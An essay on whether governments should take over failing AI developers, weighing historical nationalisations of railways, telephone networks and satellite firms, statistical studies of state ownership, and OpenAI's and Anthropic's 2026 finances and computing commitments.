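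Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment. AT&T did not fit that description. It installed 168,000 telephones in the first three months of 1919, at about $150 each, so it needed about $25 million for that quarter alone. AI developers fit the description even less. But a year of wartime inflation under the old managers is weak evidence about public ownership. Prices would have risen under private control as well, and the service suffered partly because thousands of skilled workers were in the army. The episode is better evidence about politics, because the government got the blame for every price rise and every strike and, having bought nothing, had no investment of its own to protect by staying in control.

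### WorldCom and Global Crossing

In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many of their investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. By 2002 only a few per cent of the country's long-distance fibre was in use, and prices had collapsed. Dozens of companies went bankrupt in an investment collapse on the scale of the railway mania.

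WorldCom was the largest of them. It had grown through takeovers, had about 20 million telephone customers and carried a large part of the world's internet traffic. When its growth stalled, it hid this with an accounting fraud that investigators eventually put at about $11 billion. In July 2002 it filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $107 billion, more than any American company that had filed before it. Banks lent it money to keep operating while the court sorted out its debts. Creditors exchanged most of what they were owed for shares in the reorganised company, old shareholders got nothing, and in April 2004 the business emerged under the name of MCI. Verizon bought it in 2006 for about $8.5 billion, compared with the roughly $37 billion WorldCom had paid for MCI alone in 1998.

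Global Crossing had built one of the largest private networks in the world, with cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt and listed assets of more than $22 billion, including goodwill from takeovers. In August two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. That valued the whole company at about $400 million, less than 2 per cent of its listed assets.

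The American government had several reasons not to take over either company. Their customers could go elsewhere, because the overbuilding that ruined investors had also left several networks running between most large cities. Once the court had suspended WorldCom's debt payments, its customers still paid more than it spent on serving them, so its network was more like the Insull group's power stations than Penn Central's trains. Global Crossing was losing money even before interest, but it had cash left and cut its staff heavily. American law forbids a telephone carrier to cut off its customers without the regulator's permission, so neither company could have stopped service overnight. The losses fell on shareholders and bondholders around the world, and no large bank was about to fail. The Canadian government had feared that one would when it bought the Canadian Northern.

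The closest thing to a rescue came in France. The telecom crash alone had not led governments to step in, but the French government did so because it already owned more than half of France Télécom. The company had debts of nearly €70 billion after its own buying spree, and in December 2002 the government offered it a €9 billion credit line. The company never drew on the money, but the offer calmed its lenders.

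The American government did intervene in the sale of Global Crossing, on security grounds. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia had planned to buy 61.5 per cent of the company together. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of officials from the Treasury, the Pentagon and other departments, can review foreign purchases of American companies and recommend that the president block them. Some of its members feared that Hutchison's links with China would give Beijing access to cables that carried American government traffic. Hutchison offered to give up any active role, but this did not satisfy them, and the company withdrew in April 2003. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought the whole stake at the same price.

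President Bush approved the sale of Global Crossing to Singapore Technologies Telemedia in September 2003, after the buyer had signed an agreement with the Justice Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The agreement required American directors with security clearances to oversee the company's security. The equipment that controlled its American network had to stay in the United States, and officials could inspect it. This is soft nationalisation even in the narrow sense, since officials helped to decide who would own a particular company and how it would run its network, at almost no cost to the Treasury. The buyer belongs to Temasek, the Singaporean government's investment company, so a foreign state ended up in control. Level 3, an American competitor, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt.

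### Iridium's contract with the Pentagon

Satellite companies resemble AI developers more than railways do, because they sell an advanced technology with military uses and need a great deal of money before they earn any. Iridium, which the electronics company Motorola founded, spent more than $5 billion on 66 satellites that let people make telephone calls from anywhere on Earth. It began service in November 1998, but the handsets were bulky and cost about $3,000, calls cost several dollars a minute, and ordinary mobile phones had spread much faster than its planners expected. Iridium went bankrupt after nine months of service.

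No serious buyer appeared at first. Iridium stopped commercial service in March 2000, and Motorola planned to steer the satellites into the atmosphere to burn up. The Pentagon objected. It had built its own ground station in Hawaii to use the system, and no other network worked at sea, in deserts and at the poles with a telephone a soldier could carry.

The US government could have bought the Iridium satellites cheaply, but it found a private owner and became the system's main customer. In November 2000 a bankruptcy court let a group led by Dan Colussy, a former airline executive, buy the system for $25 million, about half of one per cent of what it had cost. The next month the Pentagon signed a two-year contract worth $72 million, nearly three times the purchase price, for unlimited calls by up to 20,000 users. The government also took on some of the liability if a falling satellite hurt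 anyone, which Motorola had insisted on before it would give up the satellites.

With $5 billion of debt gone and one large customer secured, the new company needed relatively few other subscribers to break even. It joined the stock market in 2009 and later spent about $3 billion on a complete set of new satellites, launching the last in January 2019. The Pentagon has stayed a customer throughout. The contract gave it the service it needed without making it responsible for the company's other losses or for setting prices for oil rigs and yachts.

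### OneWeb and the British government

Twenty years later the British government faced a similar problem and bought shares. OneWeb, a company based in London, planned to provide internet access from 648 satellites in low orbit. It had raised more than $3 billion and launched 74 satellites when its largest investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, declined to invest more. OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. In July the British government and Bharti, an Indian telecommunications group, won the auction for it and each put in $500 million (about £400 million).

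Ministers argued that Britain needed its own satellite network, much as governments now argue for sovereign AI. After leaving the European Union, the country had lost access to the secure signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, said the deal would give Britain its first sovereign capability of this kind. This case was partly confused, because OneWeb had designed its satellites for internet access, not navigation, and made them in Florida. The senior civil servant in Sharma's department would not certify that the purchase was good value and warned that the government could lose its whole investment. Sharma had to give her a formal written order to proceed.

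Public ownership exposed OneWeb to a risk that nobody had emphasised in 2020. The company relied on Russian rockets. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and Britain imposed sanctions, the Russian space agency refused to launch the next 36 satellites unless the British government gave up its shares. The government refused, and OneWeb lost the satellites, which were already at the launch site in Kazakhstan. The company switched to American and Indian rockets, and by the spring of 2023 it had enough satellites in orbit to cover the globe.

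Meanwhile other investors had put in money, and the British stake had shrunk from over 40 per cent to under 18 per cent. In September 2023 OneWeb merged with Eutelsat, a French satellite operator in which the French state was a shareholder, and Britain ended up with 10.9 per cent of the combined company. The value of the stake has swung wildly:

| Date | Approximate value of the British stake |
|---|---|
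| July 2020, at purchase | £400 million |
| July 2022, at the price agreed for the merger | £500 million |
| September 2023, at Eutelsat's share price when the merger closed | £250 million |
| February 2025, near the shares' lowest point | £50 million |

Then, in March 2025, European governments began to worry that Ukraine might lose access to Starlink, Elon Musk's much larger satellite network, and Eutelsat's shares more than quadrupled within days. The company still needed money, and in late 2025 it raised about €1.5 billion. The French state contributed around half and became the largest shareholder, with nearly 30 per cent. Britain put in another €163 million to keep its share from shrinking.

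The purchase has done badly as an investment so far, but ministers had not justified it mainly as one. Britain has a say in OneWeb, one of very few working alternatives to Starlink, mostly through a golden share that protects its security interests in the company. A contract like Iridium's would have been cheaper, but it would not have been enough in 2020. Iridium's satellites were all in orbit when it failed, so the Pentagon only had to pay to use them. OneWeb had launched about a ninth of its satellites and had no service to sell, so somebody had to finance the rest.

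## What statistical studies found about state ownership

Economists who compare state-owned networks with private ones get conflicting results. Across 35 countries and colonies, state takeovers of railways were associated with slower construction of new lines, and European countries with state telephone monopolies tended to have fewer telephones. But Indian railways became cheaper to run after the state bought them, and in Canada a state railway and a private one performed about equally well. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which companies the state chose to own, how much competition they faced and what the researchers measured.

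### The problem of selection

Suppose a country has ten railways. Eight of them spend £80 for every £100 they take in, and two spend £110. The state buys the two failing ones to keep their trains running, and changes nothing. Anyone who then compares the two groups will find that the state railways spend nearly 40 per cent more for every pound they take in, although ownership has had no effect. Statisticians call this problem selection.

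Comparing the same company before and after a takeover avoids this mistake but can lead to the opposite one, making state ownership look better than it is. Governments often step in when a company is at its worst, and some of the recovery that follows would have happened anyway. Uniper returned to profit after gas prices fell, which would have helped any owner. To avoid both mistakes, researchers look for takeovers whose timing had nothing to do with the company's performance, or try to imitate such takeovers statistically.

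### Which governments nationalised railways

Bogart used British government reports to work out how many miles of railway the state and private companies owned in each country and year from 1860 to 1912. The reports do not list nationalisations, so Bogart treated any fall in private mileage as one. In Russia, for example, private mileage fell from 9,480 in 1894 to 8,421 in 1895, while state mileage rose by 2,309, so 1,059 miles count as nationalised. The method wrongly includes lines that companies closed and misses some purchases in years when companies also opened new lines, but its larger figures match known purchases.

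Three characteristics of a country predicted nationalisation by 1910, in a comparison of 29 countries that held wealth, population density and other factors constant:

- **Civil law.** Countries with French or German legal traditions were 65 percentage points more likely to have nationalised a significant part of their network than countries with English common law or Scandinavian law.
- **Weak limits on the executive.** Each extra point on a seven-point scale of limits on a president, monarch or prime minister lowered the probability by 27 percentage points.
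- **Strong neighbours.** An increase of about one standard deviation in the military strength of bordering countries raised it by 67 percentage points.

These figures are rough because they cover so few countries. But Bogart found the same pattern when following countries over time. States bought more as their neighbours became stronger and less as parliaments gained power. Being at war made no clear difference.

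The legal tradition may have mattered because it affected how well courts protected owners. Switzerland's railway companies had contracts that let independent arbitrators settle any dispute over a purchase. In 1896, a year before the government proposed nationalisation, a new law sent such disputes to the federal courts instead. The government then offered the five largest companies an average of 406 francs a share, when the market price had been 445.

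Bogart also estimated how much of a network the state would nationalise in richer and poorer countries, where "richer" and "dense" mean one standard deviation above the average:

| | Sparse railway network | Dense railway network |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 10% | 12% |
| Richer country | 1% | 15% |

Governments in poorer countries may have taken over lines that companies could not afford to keep open, while those in richer countries with many railways may have wanted the profits. Prussia's state railways supplied nearly a fifth of its government's revenue, and Japanese ministers cited them when arguing for buying Japan's railways. In Italy, according to the historian Albert Schram, the state sharply raised taxes on the country's most profitable railway to weaken it, and then bought it.

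The predictors also worked less well after 1912. By then, Britain, Canada and the United States, all common-law countries with strong limits on the executive, had nationalised almost nothing. Canada and Britain later nationalised railways on a large scale, so only the United States kept to the pattern for long. Today, US courts and Congress would make a takeover of AI developers harder, while military rivalry would make one more attractive. But Bogart's measure of military threats would not include China, because it counts only bordering countries.

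### Whether railways grew more slowly after a takeover

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in a country after a takeover with the change over the same years in countries without one. Suppose a country's network grew by 5 per cent a year before a takeover and 3 per cent after it, while growth in the other countries slipped from 5 per cent to 4. The country's growth would probably have fallen by 1 percentage point anyway, so the estimated effect of the takeover is a fall of 1 point rather than 2.

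In the years before a large nationalisation, the country's network grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the average. In the year of the takeover it grew 4.6 points more slowly. Two to four years afterwards the gap was still 0.8 points wider than before the takeover, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Small nationalisations made no visible difference to growth.

Railway growth had begun to fall a year before the large takeovers. Companies may have stopped building because they expected the purchase, or whatever had slowed construction may also have led the government to step in. To separate these explanations, Bogart first predicted how much of its railways a country would nationalise, using its legal tradition and the limits on its executive, and then tested whether the predicted amount was associated with slower growth. Railway troubles did not lead countries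 to adopt French law, so those troubles should not affect the prediction.

On this estimate, nationalising an extra 13 per cent of the network lowered growth by about 1.3 percentage points a year, a big loss when average growth was 3.8 per cent. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from almost nothing to about 2.5 points. A one-stage estimate with the same controls shows hardly any effect. The larger figure therefore depends on the assumption that courts and parliaments affected railway building only through nationalisation. Bogart controlled for national income and the interest rates that governments paid, but weak courts could also have deterred investors directly.

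If nationalisation did slow railway growth, there are two likely causes. Private companies may have built less because they feared the state would take over their next line for less than it was worth. And a state with no competitors could wait for traffic before building, whereas competing companies had to build first or lose the route. Slower growth was not always harmful, since some countries already had more railway than they needed. Bogart thinks it did more harm in poorer countries, where new lines often brought large benefits.

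A later paper, *A global perspective on railway inefficiency and the rise of state ownership* (Bogart, 2010), looked at costs. It estimates the lowest cost at which a country's railways could have carried their traffic, and counts spending above that as inefficiency, after allowing for luck. Inefficiency rose where the state nationalised more private lines and fell where it built more of its own. Combining these effects, Bogart estimates that the growth of state ownership made railways less inefficient in most countries. Selection may explain some of the difference between nationalised and state-built lines, because states may have bought railways that their previous owners had planned or run badly.

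### India's fixed purchase dates

British companies built India's main lines in the 1850s and 1860s under contracts that guaranteed their shareholders 5 per cent a year. The contracts also let the colonial government buy each company, but only on the 25th or 50th anniversary of signing. The government used this option every time, and by 1908 it owned all eight companies.

The state takeover of Indian railway companies comes close to a controlled experiment. The state bought every company, so it did not select the weak or the strong ones, and it could not wait for a bad year because the contracts had fixed the purchase dates decades earlier. Another twelve railway systems did not change hands, so they show what was happening to Indian railways in general. One complication is that three of the companies agreed in 1869 to postpone their purchase until the 50th anniversary.

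In *Regulation, Ownership, and Costs* (2012), Bogart and Chaudhary used this history to study running costs from 1874 to 1912. In *Off the Rails* (2015), they studied productivity, meaning the traffic a railway carried for a given amount of labour, fuel and capital combined.

| Measure | Estimated change under state ownership | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | −14% | Yes |
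| Capital per worker | +10% | Yes |
| Traffic per worker | +4% | No |
| Productivity of all inputs together | +0.4% (95% range: −7% to +8%) | No |
| Passenger fares | −1% | No |
| Freight charges | +0.1% | No |

Running costs could fall without a gain in productivity because they include wages, fuel and repairs but not capital. The state cut the number of workers, including expensive Europeans, and used more capital for each remaining worker. Capital had also become cheaper, because by the mid-1870s the government could borrow at under 4 per cent, whereas it had guaranteed the old companies' shareholders 5 per cent. The staff cuts did not lead to more accidents. Most of the saving came 11 to 15 years after the takeover, so a study covering only the first three years would have missed it.

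Bogart and Chaudhary give several reasons why other governments might not get the same result. The private companies were a weak standard of comparison, because their shareholders got 5 per cent whether or not the managers were careful. One company spent £52,000 on iron sleepers when treated timber would probably have lasted as long for about half the price. The colonial government also had no voters to please, so it could cut jobs, and it refused requests from farmers and merchants for extra lines that would not pay. It badly needed the money too, since railways brought in about 35 per cent of its gross revenue by 1912.

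The Indian figures also call for caution because in five of the eight cases the government let a new company, formed with the old directors, keep running the trains for a share of the profits. The figures are therefore better evidence about the effects of who owns and supervises a railway than about whether officials can run one.

### A state railway with a private competitor

The state-owned Canadian National was formed from failed and failing lines. After the Second World War it competed across the country with the private Canadian Pacific. Caves and Christensen (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment*, found no evidence that the state company did worse. They concluded that the benefits of competition had overcome any tendency for public ownership to be inefficient.

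Earlier figures from Caves and Christensen, quoted in Roy and Cofsky's *An Empirical Investigation for Canadian Class I Railways of Both Performance* (1985), put productivity growth between 1956 and 1975 at 3.1 per cent a year for state-owned Canadian National and 2.7 per cent for its rival, Canadian Pacific. At those rates, Canadian National's productivity would have risen about 8 per cent relative to Canadian Pacific's over the 19 years. Caves and Christensen used weights from American railways to set how much an extra passenger-mile counted compared with an extra ton-mile of freight.

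Roy and Cofsky, who worked for Canada's transport regulator, extended the comparison to 1981 and tried other ways of weighting the traffic. When they weighted it by revenue, the two companies were almost level, at 3.25 and 3.09 per cent a year. Weights from Canadian costs gave Canadian National an implausible 9.8 per cent, which they considered biased. They judged the differences too small to be significant and would not confidently attribute them to ownership.

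That caution seems right, because with only two companies nobody can separate the effect of ownership from the effects of routes or managers. A company that starts out inefficient also has more room to improve, so comparing growth rates favours it. A later study, which Bogart and Chaudhary cite, found that Canadian National's productivity rose faster just before and after its privatisation in 1995. Competition may have kept the state company level with its rival without making either as efficient as it could have been.

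### Telephones in Europe before 1914

European telephone systems in this period ranged from state monopolies to open competition, which was especially strong in Scandinavia. In *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation*, Wallsten (2005) found that the best predictor of government control was whether the state was already involved in the telegraph. Britain fits this pattern. The finding reduces the concern about one form of selection bias, because governments were apparently not just taking over failed telephone companies.

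Wallsten's *Ringing in the 20th Century*, an earlier version of the research, used data from around the world in 1913 and from Europe between 1892 and 1914. After allowing for income, it found that countries with state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones and higher long-distance prices than countries with private monopolies. Since both groups had monopolies, a lack of competition alone cannot explain the difference. Rural service was also worse under state ownership, contrary to what most people assumed, so Manitoba's public system, with its many rural lines, was evidently not typical.

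These are correlations, and the link with the telegraph suggests another explanation. A government that had spent heavily on telegraphs had a reason to hold back the telephone. If that is what happened, the problem was that the state owned both networks, and a state that owned only telephones might have done better.

Wallsten also looked at private companies whose licences let the state take over their assets. They too had fewer telephones and higher prices, much as the National Telephone Company slowed its expansion before the British state bought it. But Indian railway companies facing a purchase did not let their costs rise, and their productivity dipped only slightly, on one of two measures. The terms of purchase may explain the difference. The British terms left out future profits, whereas the Indian government paid the average share price over the previous three years, so neglecting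 the railway would have cost the shareholders money.

### Why privatisation studies usually favour private owners

Researchers have studied privatisation far more than nationalisation because governments have sold so many state companies since the 1970s. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed this work in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that privatisation usually makes companies more efficient. A later survey put the average gain in productivity at about 20 per cent, according to Bogart and Chaudhary. If nationalisation had the reverse effect, Indian railways should have become about a fifth less productive, but the largest fall in the estimated range is only 7 per cent.

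Many of the older studies used the method of a 1994 study, which compared 61 companies' results in the three years before privatisation with the three years after. This method is prone to selection bias, because governments decide which companies to sell and when. Other reforms also often happen at the same time. Eastern European governments, for example, sold their factories while opening their economies to trade, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the benefits of both to the new owners.

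A 2006 study by David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy compared privatised factories with ones the state kept, allowing for each factory's own productivity trend. Bogart and Chaudhary consider it the best study of its kind. Productivity rose after privatisation in Hungary and Romania, did not change in Ukraine and fell in Russia.

Bogart and Chaudhary also cite a study of American companies that the federal government came to own during the Second World War. It found no difference in performance between these companies and private ones. The government had taken most of these companies' shares from German and Japanese owners, so it was not rescuing failed businesses. This is probably the closest American case to the Indian purchases, but it covers only a few companies.

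### Regulation and the choice of what to measure

A private company under strict regulation may perform no better than a state company. *Economic Performance in Regulated and Unregulated Environments* (Caves, Christensen and Swanson, 1981) compared Canadian railways with American ones, which were nearly all private but had less freedom over prices and services. Productivity grew far faster in Canada, although natural conditions favoured the United States. Regulation seems to have mattered more than ownership to North American railways in the period studied. A comparison of only the state-owned Canadian National and the private Penn Central might have credited state ownership with an advantage that came from lighter regulation.

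The result can also depend on which outcome a study measures. The same takeovers in India look like a success when judged by running costs, but show no effect on productivity.

McGaughey, who compares prices and quality in water, electricity, rail and telecoms across present-day countries, reaches the most favourable conclusions about public ownership. For railways, McGaughey measures price by the fare for a typical 80-kilometre trip and quality by the share of track that is electrified. Public railways have lower fares and more electrified track by these measures, and McGaughey also finds that public telecom networks tend to have cheaper and faster internet.

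Fares are a poor guide to efficiency, however, because a government can lower them by paying part of the cost from taxes. Electrified track is also a poor measure of American railways, which mainly carry freight over long distances with diesel engines. McGaughey does raise the problem of subsidies when they make private ownership look better, pointing out that the figures for private internet networks leave out large sums of state aid.

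McGaughey compares countries at a single point in time, and acknowledges the need for data that follow ownership over time. Rich countries can afford both good services and public ownership, so finding the two together does not show that one causes the other. Still, the comparison shows that public ownership does not fail everywhere, because state-owned networks are common in rich countries and many of them work well.

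### What carries over to an AI developer

These researchers measured passengers, freight, telephones and electricity, which change little from year to year. None of them studied a company whose main product changes every few months. A ministry could not judge an AI developer by the same kind of measure, because a new model may do work that the last one could not.

For an AI developer, the pace of improvement matters more than a one-off loss of efficiency. If its costs are falling as fast as the quality-adjusted price of language models did between 2024 and 2026, a 7 per cent loss of productivity, the worst case for India, would set it back about five weeks. But if state ownership slowed the rate of improvement by a fifth, its costs would be about 15 per cent higher than otherwise after one year and twice as high after five.

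The most relevant results are therefore the ones about growth. In Wallsten's study, state monopolies were slower to spread a technology that was still new. The railways in Bogart's study also tended to grow more slowly after a takeover. Both results count against nationalisation, but neither is strong evidence, because laying cable or track mostly takes money and permission, while a lab also has to decide which research ideas to try. Canadian National kept pace with a private company for decades, but the two were competing. A government would keep this competitive pressure if it bought one developer and left the others private, but not if it merged them all.

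Most of the conditions that helped in India would be missing if a government nationalised an AI developer. AI developers don't guarantee their investors a dividend, so their managers already have a reason to watch costs, and an elected government would face demands from voters and staff that India's colonial government could ignore. One condition might still hold, because a government that relied on a lab's models for defence would have a strong reason to keep the lab working well, just as India's rulers needed the railways to move troops as well as to raise money.

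Bogart found that states did better with railways they built than with ones they bought. This might favour setting up a new public lab over buying an existing one, but a new lab would have to catch up with competitors that were still improving, whereas a railway built ten years late could still be useful for a century.

These studies provide even less evidence about safety, which is the strongest economic reason for the state to own a developer. The closest thing to a test comes from the Indian railways, where the accident record did not change under state ownership. It is a limited test because accidents are easy to count, while the theory of incomplete contracts is about harm that outsiders cannot easily foresee.

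The Indian terms of purchase would also protect an AI developer less well, because its researchers can resign as soon as they hear that the state plans to take it over.

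## What would be left to take over if an AI developer failed

A bankrupt railway leaves behind track, land and stations, and many of its customers have no other line to use. If an AI developer went bankrupt, it would leave model weights that lose most of their value within a year or so, leases on other companies' data centres, and customers and staff who are free to go elsewhere. A government that took it over would mostly be buying an organisation, and would have to keep it from breaking up.

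### Revenue, losses and commitments in late 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus an American company files before first selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter figures in November. OpenAI has put off listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

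| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | Not known | $0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9bn | Profit of about $2.5bn |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $730bn | $895bn |

The two columns are not quite comparable. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, and OpenAI may adjust for different things. The figure for OpenAI's commitments is from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which adds up signed contracts at their maximum value.

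Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looked close to failing. Anthropic lost money in the third quarter mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs far more than renting on a long contract (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027 (AdValorem, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1*), so it could pay two years of such bills with no revenue. OpenAI depends more on its investors. In July it told them to expect $856 billion of spending on computing, up from the $600 billion it gave in February, and it expected to burn $278 billion of cash (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says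 $856bn*).

The danger for Anthropic comes later. It expects to incur nearly half of its $895 billion of commitments before the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue has to grow by about half to cover the contracts alone, before salaries.

The outcome in the railway cases depended on whether customers' payments covered the cost of running the trains. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on the computing that answered its customers' requests. It spent several times as much on computing for research. On those figures, a bankrupt Anthropic could keep serving its customers without public money, as the Insull group's power stations did and Penn Central could not. But while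 a power station built in 1930 was still useful in 1940, Anthropic's customers would leave for better models if it stopped its research. The research bill is therefore closer to a running cost, such as wages or fuel, than to a debt that a court can cancel.

### Who owns the data centres

The developers own almost none of the machinery. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of the data centres and chips that run its models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has also agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, using Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

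Anthropic has begun to set up its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct, but partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. OpenAI has similar arrangements. It has contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. In August 2026 it also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which is owned by OpenAI's investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

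If a developer failed, its suppliers would therefore keep the machines, but they would also be among its largest creditors, and some might fail too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that the largest AI commitments to Nscale, a young data-centre company, equal 3,133 times its yearly revenue, and those to SB Energy 2,057 times. Oracle's exposure is much smaller, at 9.9 times, but still heavy. As with the Canadian Northern and its bank, a government might worry less about the AI developer than about whoever had borrowed to build its data centres.

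### Chips, leases, weights and customers

Chips and the equipment around them account for about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre, by Tully's figures, and they age faster than the rest of it. Cloud companies generally write their servers off over five or six years. Some investors think that is too long, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity, and an owner with limited power will eventually want to replace the old ones. Old chips still sell while computing is scarce, but they would fetch much less after an investment collapse, when several owners would be selling at once.

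A lease could be very valuable or a liability, depending on how its price compares with current prices. In a companion article, Cape Fear Advisors found that customers who commit for five years pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year for each megawatt of capacity, while those who commit for only three to six months pay about $40 million. Suppose a developer fails with several years left on a lease for a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) at $13 million a megawatt each year. If short-term prices are still $40 million, the lease saves its holder $27 billion a year. If they have dropped to $8 million, the holder overpays by $5 billion a year. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep its good contracts and reject its bad ones, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages, so a buyer would take the lease in the first case and refuse it in the second. A developer's leases might therefore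 be valuable if it failed through its own mistakes, but not if it failed because demand for AI had slumped.

The model's weights are the easiest asset to transfer, but they are also the hardest to price. A copy works as well as the original, so creditors could sell the model to several buyers, although each extra copy would make the others worth less. A government that only wanted the model for its own use could buy a copy without taking over the company. The price would depend on how far the model is ahead of those that are free to download, a lead that Goldstein and Salib put at about six months. Some national security value might last longer, since a government may want to keep a dangerous model away from other buyers even after better ones exist.

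If Anthropic failed, a buyer would need to reassure its customers within days. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, less than Anthropic took in during the previous three months. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

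### Whether the staff would stay

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

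Microsoft could make OpenAI's staff a convincing offer because it ran the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to its technology. It needed only the people, and it could have hired them without paying OpenAI's owners because California, where most of the staff worked, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

The OpenAI staff only threatened to leave, and most of them wanted to keep their company. Many also had a financial reason to stay, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Bankruptcy would remove that reason by making their shares worthless. But OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and many other senior people in 2024 and went on releasing leading models. So a buyer could probably keep going after losing famous individuals, but not after losing whole teams. Anthropic, however,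 lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

AI may weaken the staff's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do the research that improves AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In early November Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November it said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen current ones do. If models could do most of the research, a buyer with the weights and enough chips could carry on with a few dozen people, and a mass resignation would matter much less.

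Automating research would make a developer easier to take over, but no more like a railway. Automated research uses enormous amounts of computing, so the buyer would depend on the data-centre owners instead of the staff. The few people who still directed the research would be harder to replace, since each would be responsible for more of it. Rivals would be automating their research too, so a model held by a court for six months would fall further behind than it would today. A developer that was ahead in automated research would also be unlikely to go bankrupt, unless it had signed for far more computing than it could pay for.

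### A railway and an AI developer after one year and after five

A simple example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that a railway and an AI developer have each spent $10 billion and then fail. Neither invests in anything new while its creditors argue, although both carry out ordinary repairs. The example assumes that:

- the railway spent $3 billion on land, embankments and bridges, which keep their value, and $7 billion on rails, sleepers and signals, which wear out evenly over 30 years
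- the developer spent $9 billion on creating its model and $1 billion on chips, which lose their value evenly over five years
- the cost of training an equally good model halves every eight months, the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite
- each asset is worth what it would cost to replace

| | At failure | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, embankments and bridges | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |
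| Rails, sleepers and signals | $7.0bn | $6.8bn | $5.8bn |
| **Railway** | **$10.0bn** | **$9.8bn** | **$8.8bn** |
| Model weights | $9.0bn | $3.2bn | $0.05bn |
| Chips | $1.0bn | $0.8bn | Nothing |
| **AI developer** | **$10.0bn** | **$4.0bn** | **$0.05bn** |

Replacement cost is a generous estimate of what both companies' assets are worth. Nobody would pay $8.8 billion for a railway line with no traffic, and Britain's railway mania produced many such lines. Nor would anyone pay $3.2 billion for a year-old model if a better one were free to download. But the railway's buyer can wait for traffic to recover, as the courts and Congress did for nearly six years after Penn Central failed. The replacement cost of the model in this example would fall by more than 80 per cent in 21 months, the time WorldCom spent in bankruptcy.

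The table also leaves out the organisation. If its staff stayed, they could train a new model, and that ability might be worth more than anything in the table. But whoever rescued an AI developer would have to start paying for the next model from the first week, before knowing whether the business could ever support itself.

### The proposal to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic after a collapse

Schneier and Sanders made their proposal in August 2026, after shares in Nvidia and SpaceX had fallen and some investors had begun to doubt that AI labs would ever make lasting profits. They argue that the government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets reject them and they start to fail. It would then split each company into two parts. One would do research and develop products as a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The other would run the computing as a utility, with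 local or regional owners and strict rules on its prices.

They expect public labs to be more open, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and waste less on rival training runs. They would give executives and investors no payoff and bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service, and anyone who objected could work elsewhere.

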